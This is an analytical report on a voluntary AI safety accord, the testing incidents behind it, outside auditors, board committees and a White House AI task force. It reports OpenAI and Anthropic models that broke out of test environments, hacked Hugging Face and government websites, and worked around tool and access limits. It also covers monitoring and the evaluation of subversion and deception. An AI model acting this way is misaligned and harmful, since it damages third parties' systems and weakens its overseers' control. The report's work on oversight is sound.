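In response, OpenAI locked away the model, delayed its largest training runs and isolated its test environments more strictly. It now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or testing. It also set clearer rules about who must respond to an alert, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, someone would have had to justify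 letting the run continue on 27 June.

### The warnings from OpenAI's staff

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed senior executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, according to The New York Times, whose reporters saw the messages (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, 2026). *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a passage in which the two employees said that no extra security measures followed. Their complaint closely matches the monitoring gap that OpenAI admitted in August.

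*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the story, includes OpenAI's reply. Spokesman Drew Pusateri said OpenAI was committed to safety, took every report seriously and had internal channels for raising concerns. He acknowledged that it needed to improve its safety work faster, and said it had slowed some AI development. In the remarks 杨 reports, Pusateri did not deny that the executives had sent those replies.

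Employees also said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made most of the daily security decisions, while Altman was not deeply involved. When Brockman signed the accord on the day the story appeared, he promised to empower an internal team, but he already had much of that power himself.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and longtime critic of its approach to safety, blamed poor security and careless training that left models inclined to behave this way. He said other AI companies were not much better. The emails are stronger evidence than his opinion because they show what executives knew before anything went wrong.

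Five people familiar with the matter later told Reuters that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about security practices even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The story followed OpenAI's discovery of a recording device in an executive conference room. Protecting an office from spies is a different job from monitoring an AI model, so the report supports the general complaint about OpenAI's priorities more than the specific one about testing.

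The accord as worded probably would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had not intended its monitoring to cover these tests, so an internal team could have found that everything was operating "as intended". The attack would have clearly breached the accord's promise that models would not hack, but only after the fact. The accord might still have shortened the episode, because a team responsible for getting problems fixed would have had good reason to connect the sighting in May with the alert in June. Stopping the tests then would have spared Hugging Face. But the executives who turned down two employees' request for better monitoring would also have decided how much power to give the team.

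### The Australian government websites

During an internal evaluation, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent was trying to look up an answer about public spending on medicines. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) dates the incident to 18 June. OpenAI said the files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

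Smalley and Greig report that, besides the portal, the breaches affected the Victorian Department of Health and the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales. OpenAI decided that activity on a fourth site, which belongs to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, was consistent with public access and did not need disclosure. According to ABC News, OpenAI disclosed on 2 October that a model had collected unpublished fire statistics from the New South Wales parks service. State officials believed that this had also happened in June. In the United States, OpenAI's agents had tried and failed to breach the Department of Education's website over the summer.

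OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in mid-August, about eight weeks after it happened, and only because it was reviewing old activity after the attack on Hugging Face. It notified the Australian government almost four weeks later, on 10 September, in an email to a general inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September and called the delay and the manner of notification unacceptable.

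OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It said it had wanted to investigate first so it could give a full account, but accepted that it should have shared its early findings. Wanting to investigate first was a reasonable excuse for a delay of a few days, but not four weeks, because a government cannot check its own systems for damage until someone tells it where to look. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October about new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

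OpenAI's main change was cutting off live internet access in the research environments involved. Models there now use stored copies of web pages, so they can look things up but cannot interact with the real sites. OpenAI also said its current monitoring would have detected the activity and called in staff to review it urgently. The stored copies are probably the better safeguard because they don't depend on anyone noticing a problem in time.

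The accord would probably have sped up detection in this case. OpenAI wrote that its models had accessed the Australian sites during training and evaluation, and the accord requires companies to monitor alignment during training. A robust system could have found the breach within hours or days instead of two months. Such a system might not have prevented the breach, because a monitor that alerts staff afterwards does not block the action. The accord would not have shortened the delay between mid-August and 10 September, because it does not require a company to warn anyone.

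### Anthropic's test environments

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models, including Mythos 5 and an internal research model, had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in three incidents. It found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

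In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, Anthropic found a batch that its first search had missed. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had gone undetected for about seven months. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 September, together with the results of its much larger search of 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as severe. The four incidents do not include a separate one that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Mythos 5.

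All four incidents took place in tests built by the same partner. Claude's instructions wrongly described the setting as a simulation with no internet access. That makes attacking a real system more forgivable than what OpenAI's agents did, since they had broken out of their environment. But the false instructions don't fully explain Claude's behavior. When Anthropic's researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely.

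Anthropic considered the behaviour misaligned but narrow. The models kept to the exercise they had been given and sometimes tried to stop. They worked alone and did not hide their actions. The company thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

Besides fixing the connection, Anthropic built an automatic check that looks for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The check blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also reviewed recent tests of unreleased models. It found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own test environments to reach external systems, but it found more configuration mistakes that models had exploited without compromising anything outside those environments.

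These four incidents are the strongest argument for the accord. The test environment was supposed to be offline but was online, and the internal team's job is to find controls that fail in this way. Trying to load an outside website from the test environment before each run would probably have prevented all four incidents. However, the environment came from a partner, while the accord refers to a company's own controls. A team that checked only Anthropic's systems would have missed the fault.

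### Anthropic's October disclosure

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) came out on 9 October, ten days after the signing. It describes less serious behaviour in more ordinary work. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on another organisation's server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a restriction or a fee, and got around limits on its web-reading tool. Some cases involved the websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It judged the impact minimal. It did not name the organisations and gave less detail than it otherwise would have, both at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

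A Korean summary of the disclosure, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), explains that in most cases Claude could not finish a task as set and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic thought clearer instructions about what was allowed might have prevented some of the failures, but accepted that people give models vague tasks every day. The company turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring were adequate.

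The accord would have made a difference in only some of these cases. The promise about hacking clearly covers running commands on someone else's server, and probably covers getting at restricted data. Better monitoring could have revealed both sooner. But if the website offered the sensitive form to the public, submitting it was arguably not hacking, and Anthropic could have technically kept its promise even though Claude sent something it should not have.

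## External auditors and board committees

Under the accord's third and fourth pledges, a committee of directors acts on what an outside auditor or evaluator reports. The directors cannot act on a fault that the outsider never looked for, and a frank report is of little use if they cannot overrule the chief executive.

Outsiders can help because the people who build a control tend to trust their own assumptions about it. Anthropic's staff believed a test environment was offline, and nobody checked. Unlike the two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring, directors have the authority to tell a chief executive to delay a release.

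### What an audit is worth

An auditor normally examines only what the contract covers. If the contract covers only a company's public chatbot, the auditor has no reason to open the logs of a research prototype, such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Until recently, outsiders usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, gives three reasons why this is too late. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, including whether its monitoring covers everywhere the model runs. And a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

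An auditor also needs criteria. An auditor can easily check whether staff answered alerts within the 24 hours that company policy allows. Judging whether 24 hours is fast enough requires an outside standard, and the accord does not supply one. Such standards are scarce, partly because, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

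Evaluators can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, the lowest level, they can only send the model requests and read its answers, as any customer can. With more access, they can read its chain of thought or test a version without safeguards. White-box access extends to the model's internal workings, which may show that it recognised a test even if it never mentioned this. To find out whether staff ignored an alert, evaluators need incident logs, internal messages and private conversations with employees, because no level of access to the model would reveal this.

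Competence is a separate problem because the work requires two kinds of expertise that rarely go together. Researchers who study AI models know how a capability test can mislead, while professional auditors know how to draw a fair sample of records, trace a decision to the person who made it, and confirm that a fix has lasted. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

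An auditor who depends on the company's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Evaluators who take no money from the company may have the same reason, because they can't do their work without the access it gives them.

The company may also want to edit the report. It has good reasons to remove some details, such as an unrepaired security hole or a training method that rivals could copy, but it could also remove findings that are merely embarrassing. A sensible compromise is to let the evaluator tell readers that material was removed and whether the conclusions depend on it. If only the directors can read the report, customers and regulators have to trust the company's description of it.

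### How the law treats financial auditors

American companies with publicly traded shares must have an outside firm audit their accounts. Until 2002, auditors mostly regulated themselves. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work for the company. Enron collapsed the next year after years of false accounts, and the scandal put Andersen out of business.

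Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The law bars an auditor from keeping a client's books or designing its financial information systems, since the auditor would then be checking its own work. The partner who leads an audit must hand it over after five years. If someone who worked on the audit becomes the client's chief executive or finance chief within a year, the firm generally can no longer audit that client. A committee of independent directors hires the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work, so the managers being audited do not formally choose their auditor. The law also makes it illegal to mislead an auditor in order to falsify the accounts.

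The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from the work. Its inspectors visit the largest firms every year and review some of their audits. In 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, they found that the firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Inspectors pick riskier audits, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. That is still a high rate for a profession with detailed standards, legal duties and more than a century of practice.

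The accord has no equivalent to these rules. It also does not require the board committee to choose the auditor, though a company could easily arrange this without a new law.

Some parts of financial auditing don't transfer to AI. A company's accounts cover a year that has ended, while a model may change between the auditor's visit and the report. A model may also detect that it is being audited, which a ledger cannot do. But both fields have the same problem with auditors' loyalties, and Meta has already been through a closer precedent than financial auditing.

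A privacy order that took effect in 2012 required Facebook to have an outside assessor review its privacy controls every two years. The accounting firm PwC, which did the reviews, concluded that the controls worked well enough in the two years up to February 2017 to give reasonable assurance of privacy. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of users, but the public version of PwC's assessment did not mention this.

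The FTC tightened the terms in its 2019 settlement. The assessor had to do its own fact-gathering and testing rather than rely mainly on what Facebook's managers told it, and the FTC could approve or remove the assessor. In 2023 the FTC reported that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy programme. The stricter terms probably helped, though a different firm and a changed programme could account for some of the difference.

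### Two auditors at one company

Avani Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and AI systems. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomed the accord but objected that it does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments of the kind Desai recommends, so stricter rules would probably bring it business. The objection is still sound, and readers can check it against the accord's text.

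Two audits of the same company could differ widely. In a hypothetical example, a company called Larkspur trains a frontier model and uses monitoring software to flag agents that seem to be breaking into other systems. It asks two firms, Alder and Birch, how they would audit it.

Alder helped Larkspur design the monitoring software two years ago. It offers to spend three weeks checking the service that customers use against Larkspur's written policy. It would take 200 alerts from the last quarter and check whether staff reviewed each one within the required 24 hours. If they did so in 194 cases, Alder would report that the controls were operating as intended and recommend better staffing at weekends.

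Birch has never worked for Larkspur and wants the same access as an engineer. It lists every place where the model runs and finds twelve. The monitoring software covers nine of them, and the other three are research runs. Birch then stages 50 harmless break-ins, 40 in the monitored places and 10 in the research runs. The software flags 30 of the break-ins in the monitored places and none in the research runs, so it misses 20 of the 50.

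Alder could not have found any of this, even by sampling ten times as many alerts. The software produces no alert for an attack it misses, so a sample of alerts can only show how well staff respond to what the software catches. Alder also helped design the software, so it is unlikely to question the design.

Birch's report would have gaps too. Its staged attacks resemble known methods, so the 75% success rate in the monitored places may be too high for new ones. The model may have behaved well because it detected that it was being evaluated. If Larkspur changes the software a month later, the figures will be out of date. Larkspur might also remove the number of unmonitored research runs before publication, arguing that it would help attackers.

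Either firm would satisfy the accord's wording, because both are outside the company, own none of its shares, and assess whether controls are operating as intended. Larkspur never intended the software to cover research, so Birch's most important finding arguably falls outside the assessment the accord calls for. If a federal law like Sarbanes-Oxley applied, Alder's earlier design work would probably disqualify it. Under the accord, Larkspur can hire Alder, which is quicker and cheaper, and Larkspur's directors would learn about six late reviews.

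Desai borrows most of these remedies from existing practice. Assessors would disclose their commercial relationships before starting, work to defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. They would report what they had left out as well as what they had found. Desai also wants smaller developers to be able to afford the assessments. As a sign of progress, Desai cites a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. It combines an established type of security audit with quarterly technical tests of agents. Quarterly tests suit a business that buys an AI agent, but a company training a frontier model may need something closer to continuous observation.

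### Anthropic's evaluators

In September, before the accord existed, Amodei committed Anthropic to stronger outside assessment by "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. The announcement mentioned both Amodei's commitment and the accord's pledge on auditors.

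Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to its internal tools, EconoTimes reports. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that the company cannot veto their conclusions. It can, however, require them to remove certain sensitive information. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

Anthropic compared the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The team has similar access but less power. A bank examiner's agency can order the bank to change its conduct. METR's staff can publish criticism, but Anthropic decides how to respond.

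METR had already shown that a critical outsider can improve a company's account of its own risks. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems taking over research and development. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from this was very low, citing a staff survey. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic was expected to revise the public report.

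The first large product of the new arrangement was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks from 12 August, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

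Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, and METR could disclose the redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR wrote that it had shared its main conclusions freely but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it removed the details because they could speed up other developers. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

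The explanation is plausible, since competitors would value a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research. But readers cannot check the central estimate and have to trust METR's judgement. They know about this limitation only because the contract allowed METR to disclose it.

Anthropic's own August risk report also differed significantly between its public and private versions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

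METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator with only the public version of the Risk Report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

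METR took no money from Anthropic for the assessment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units used to measure and charge for model use. METR used most of them to analyse data. It discloses that it has received access and tokens from several AI companies. Free tokens are a modest conflict of interest compared with an audit fee. Access is a bigger one, because Anthropic can decline to renew it. In its October announcement, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Any evaluator that relies on a company's goodwill for access would struggle to fully meet the requirement of operational independence.

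Accenture, a consulting firm that also evaluates Anthropic's models, has a possible conflict of interest. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such work. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will test models, their alignment and their safeguards. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and since late 2025 it has had a business group devoted to Anthropic's products. If Faculty found a serious fault in Claude, it could hurt Accenture's sales.

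Financial regulators can penalize an auditor for having business ties to a company it audits, even if the audits are accurate. In 2004 a judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission barred Ernst & Young from accepting new publicly traded audit clients for six months because it had jointly marketed services with PeopleSoft, a software company whose accounts it audited. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

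### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, Altman promised to match Anthropic by giving outside evaluators employee-level access. Two months later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. The terms also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

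The scopes are narrow. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which a team of six is to investigate whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The work includes checking whether training encourages subversion, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right it considered essential.

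Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project, in which Transluce staff will work on site for six weeks and review OpenAI's own alignment tests. The review will include how well the tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by a trick instead of doing the task). Such a review is close to what the accord asks for, and it matters because a company whose tests miss deception may honestly report that it found none.

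None of this amounts to employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and was glad that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but reached the same conclusion about access. He noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He thought the agreements plausibly did fulfil the accord. If they do, the accord holds OpenAI to a lower standard than Altman set seventeen days before the signing.

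Restricted access caused problems within weeks. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said in early December that OpenAI had narrowed the project. The limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Readers can easily mistake an inconclusive report for good news. Apollo had secured the right to discuss the limits, so the public learned of them before the project ended.

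The assessors also have ties to the industry. Apollo had worked with OpenAI on testing its methods for preventing deceptive behaviour, so it may now be assessing models shaped by research it contributed to. It also offers a monitoring product. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, took investment from Anthropic in 2025, so a rival partly owns one of OpenAI's assessors. These ties don't show that either group is biased. The field is small, and most people who understand frontier models have ties to the companies that make them. A rule as strict as the one for accountants might exclude almost everyone qualified to do the work, so disclosure is probably more practical for now.

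### Whether these arrangements satisfy the accord

Both companies can claim to have partnered with an independent evaluator, but it is less clear whether anyone has assessed if their "controls, monitoring and detection" are working. METR's November report on Anthropic measured the speed of research instead, though METR's access would allow it to assess the controls later. OpenAI's assessors come closer, because Transluce is reviewing the company's alignment tests and Apollo is examining whether anyone could detect subversion. But the accord also covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and neither project centres on them. Anthropic's evaluators include SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit that could cover biology.

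Splitting the work can also leave gaps. If four assessors each have a separate scope, all of them could do their part well without anyone checking, say, who receives an alert at night. In a financial audit, one firm signs an opinion on the accounts as a whole, even if other firms did part of the work. The accord does not ask for an overall opinion, but a company could still ask one assessor to list what the others had left out, which would take little time and no extra access.

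METR has worked with two more signatories. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR used this access to assess the risk that misaligned agents pose inside the companies. Unless the report noted otherwise, none of the four had redacted anything important to its conclusions. A similar assessment would make a decent audit if it were repeated every year and covered the other dangers the accord names.

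All six signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, Stan reports. Anthropic and OpenAI have named evaluators and linked them to the accord. As of early December, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX do not appear to have named theirs. METR would be an obvious choice for several of them, but the nonprofit spent eleven weeks on one question at one company, so it could not audit all six thoroughly with its present staff. It also might not want to be called an auditor, since it once objected when people described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as audits.

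### The boards behind the committees

A company's board of directors can dismiss its chief executive. Shareholders usually elect the directors, so whoever controls the votes eventually controls the board. Founders often keep that control by holding a class of shares with extra votes. If a founder owns 14 of a company's 100 shares, and those 14 carry ten votes each while the other 86 carry one, the founder casts 140 of the 226 votes, or 62%. Zuckerberg's position at Meta is very close to this.

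The table describes the position in 2025, before SpaceX absorbed xAI and before Anthropic's planned stock market listing.

| Company | Who controls the choice of directors | Board-level oversight of AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust whose members own no shares can elect a majority | The board and the trust receive reports under the company's safety policy |
| Google (Alphabet) | The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half the votes between them | No dedicated committee; an audit and compliance committee has a broad remit |
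| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes | No dedicated committee; separate committees cover audit and risk, and privacy |
| Nvidia | Ordinary shareholders; Jensen Huang has less than 4% of the votes | No dedicated committee |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | A Safety and Security Committee that can halt a release |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk, with about four-fifths of the votes | No committee publicly known |

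OpenAI is the only signatory that clearly had the kind of committee the accord describes. It set up its Safety and Security Committee in 2024, and Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it in 2025. Altman was initially a member but left within months. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured commitments that the committee would remain and could require safety measures, including stopping a release.

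The committee belongs to the foundation's board, most of whose members also sit on the company's board, so it is less separate from the business than its formal structure suggests. It also can do little about problems it does not know about. The two employees who warned about monitoring wrote to executives, and there is no public sign that their emails reached the committee before the attack on Hugging Face. The accord's fourth pledge would help if the company took it seriously, because the people who run the controls would have to report directly to the committee. A company could go further and let any employee write to the committee without telling a manager.

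Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no Anthropic shares and can elect most of the directors. The directors they choose therefore do not owe their seats to the founders or investors. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. The trust does not examine controls, so the company would still need a committee to read the auditors' reports.

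At Meta and SpaceX, the person who signed the accord also controls the votes. Directors there can still pass a stock exchange's test of independence, because the test does not cover whether they need the founder's votes to keep their seats. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed the accord but does not control the votes. A committee with the support of the founders, Page and Brin, could overrule him, but neither founder signed the accord. Huang dominates Nvidia as its founder and longtime chief executive, but he would need other shareholders' support to replace a director.

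The FTC tried to deal with Zuckerberg's voting power in its 2019 privacy order. Meta had to create a privacy committee of independent directors, nominated by a separate independent committee, and the order made the privacy committee's members harder to remove. The outside assessor reports to the privacy committee every quarter, and Zuckerberg must personally certify that the company is complying. The accord's auditor and board committee look a lot like a voluntary version of this arrangement, without the protection against removal or an agency that can read the reports.

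### What a committee can compel

The committee's powers come from company law and from the charter the full board gives it. Under Delaware law, a board can delegate all of its authority to a committee except on a few matters, such as changing the company's bylaws. Depending on its charter, a committee could be limited to reading reports and making recommendations, or it could have the power to demand any document, question any employee, hire its own experts, replace the auditor, and order the company to stop a training run. Under the accord, the committee is supposed to "ensure" that the company fixes its problems, but the board does not have to give it the broader powers.

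Even a strong committee is too slow to manage an emergency. Outside directors have other jobs and may meet only once every month or two, while OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems over three days. The committee can help most by deciding in advance who may stop a run, what evidence they need, and who must agree before it restarts. It can then ask the auditor to test whether the people authorized to stop a run actually do so, for example by staging an alert on a Sunday.

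Formal authority can also fail when the stakes are high. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Nearly all the company's employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and within five days he had an agreement to return. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board. They had the legal power to dismiss him, but had not convincingly explained their decision to the people the company depended on. A committee that could support an order to halt with an auditor's detailed report would be in a stronger position.

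A founder with a majority of the votes could still replace directors who ordered a halt, though usually not in secret. A listed American company must tell investors when a director resigns over a disagreement with the company about its operations, policies or practices, if an executive knows that is the reason. It must also file any letter the director has written about the disagreement. A committee member at Meta could use that rule, by resigning, to tell the public that the company had refused to fix a dangerous model.

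## The White House task force and its deadlines

On 29 September, Trump told reporters that he would name about ten people to a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise". The committee would watch all six companies, whereas a board committee can act only inside its own company. Rugaber and colleagues reported that in the coming days, after consulting with industry, Trump would also name someone to oversee the agreement. It was unclear whether the ten would be officials, executives or outside experts.

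### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a federal AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its job is to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America in the lead and to protect the interests of all Americans, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. It reports to him and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

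Four officials lead it.

| Official | Role | Government post | What the post allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Chair | Director of national intelligence | Coordinating the intelligence agencies, but not regulating companies |
| Andrew Ferguson | Vice chair | Chairman of the FTC | Investigating companies that deceive consumers |
| Scott Kupor | Vice chair | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Setting policy for the federal workforce |
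| Emil Michael | Vice chair | Undersecretary of defence and the Pentagon's chief technology officer | Influencing which AI systems the military uses |

Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also belong to the task force, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, which makes him a better fit for an accord that relies on auditors and board committees than his current job suggests. Kupor used to be managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI and xAI.

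A president can set up a task force without Congress, but he cannot give it any power over private companies that the law has not already given to some part of the government. The task force therefore has to rely on what its members can do in their own posts. Ferguson's commission could act on a false claim about an audit. Michael's department is a large customer and can put pressure on its suppliers. In early 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on the military's use of Claude, and Anthropic sued. The department wanted fewer restrictions on a model in that dispute, so it is an odd precedent for enforcing safety promises. It is unclear whether the task force has any staff or budget of its own.

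The task force is probably the body Trump had promised. He announced it within days, as he had said he would. Clayton fits the description of the overseer because he helps run the force's working group on the accord. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, also take part in the force's work. With the six members already named, that makes eight people, close to the ten suggested on 29 September. But the force's job is much wider than overseeing the accord, and all eight work for the president, so they are not independent overseers.

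Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the task force would have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to determine the federal government's responsibility, according to Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's headline from the same interview, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), suggests that the task force had ruled out some answers before it began. Its mandate also included reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", according to Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026).

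### The first weeks

The task force acted before holding an official meeting. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, and the task force responded by telling AI companies to report any rogue behaviour and correct it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the developers. The task force's leaders warned that late notification and inadequate correction "will not be tolerated".

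As worded, the warning goes further than the accord, which does not require companies to tell the government anything. But the warning did not create a legal duty either. If a company kept quiet about an incident, the task force would first have to find out, and then one of its members could act only if the company had broken a law.

At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the force adopted its charter. This started the 120-day clock, which runs out on 12 February 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Clayton and Cairncross run the working group on the accord, and Michael is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Attendees did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Bloomberg reported.

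The reporting system could be more useful than anything in the accord. OpenAI took almost four weeks to tell the Australian government about a breach it had discovered, and a fixed channel with a time limit would remove most excuses for such a delay. But a report to the Pentagon does not help the owner of a hacked website unless somebody passes it on, and companies may hesitate to describe their models' weaknesses to a department that also buys the models.

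The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The last topic is the closest to the accord. However, the council has a stake in the subject, since Trump's appointees in March 2026 included Zuckerberg and Huang, who both signed the accord, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin.

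Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, was more hopeful about the task force. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he argued that the industry can regulate itself effectively, but that safety, security and public trust require it to work with others, including the government. Clayton's post lends some support to this argument, because intelligence agencies may know that a foreign government is trying to steal a model or is using one to plan an attack, which an auditor hired by a company is unlikely to discover. The agencies are less able to judge whether a company's monitoring works. Most of the government's experience in testing frontier models is at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and none of the task force's four leaders comes from that department.

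### The December deadlines

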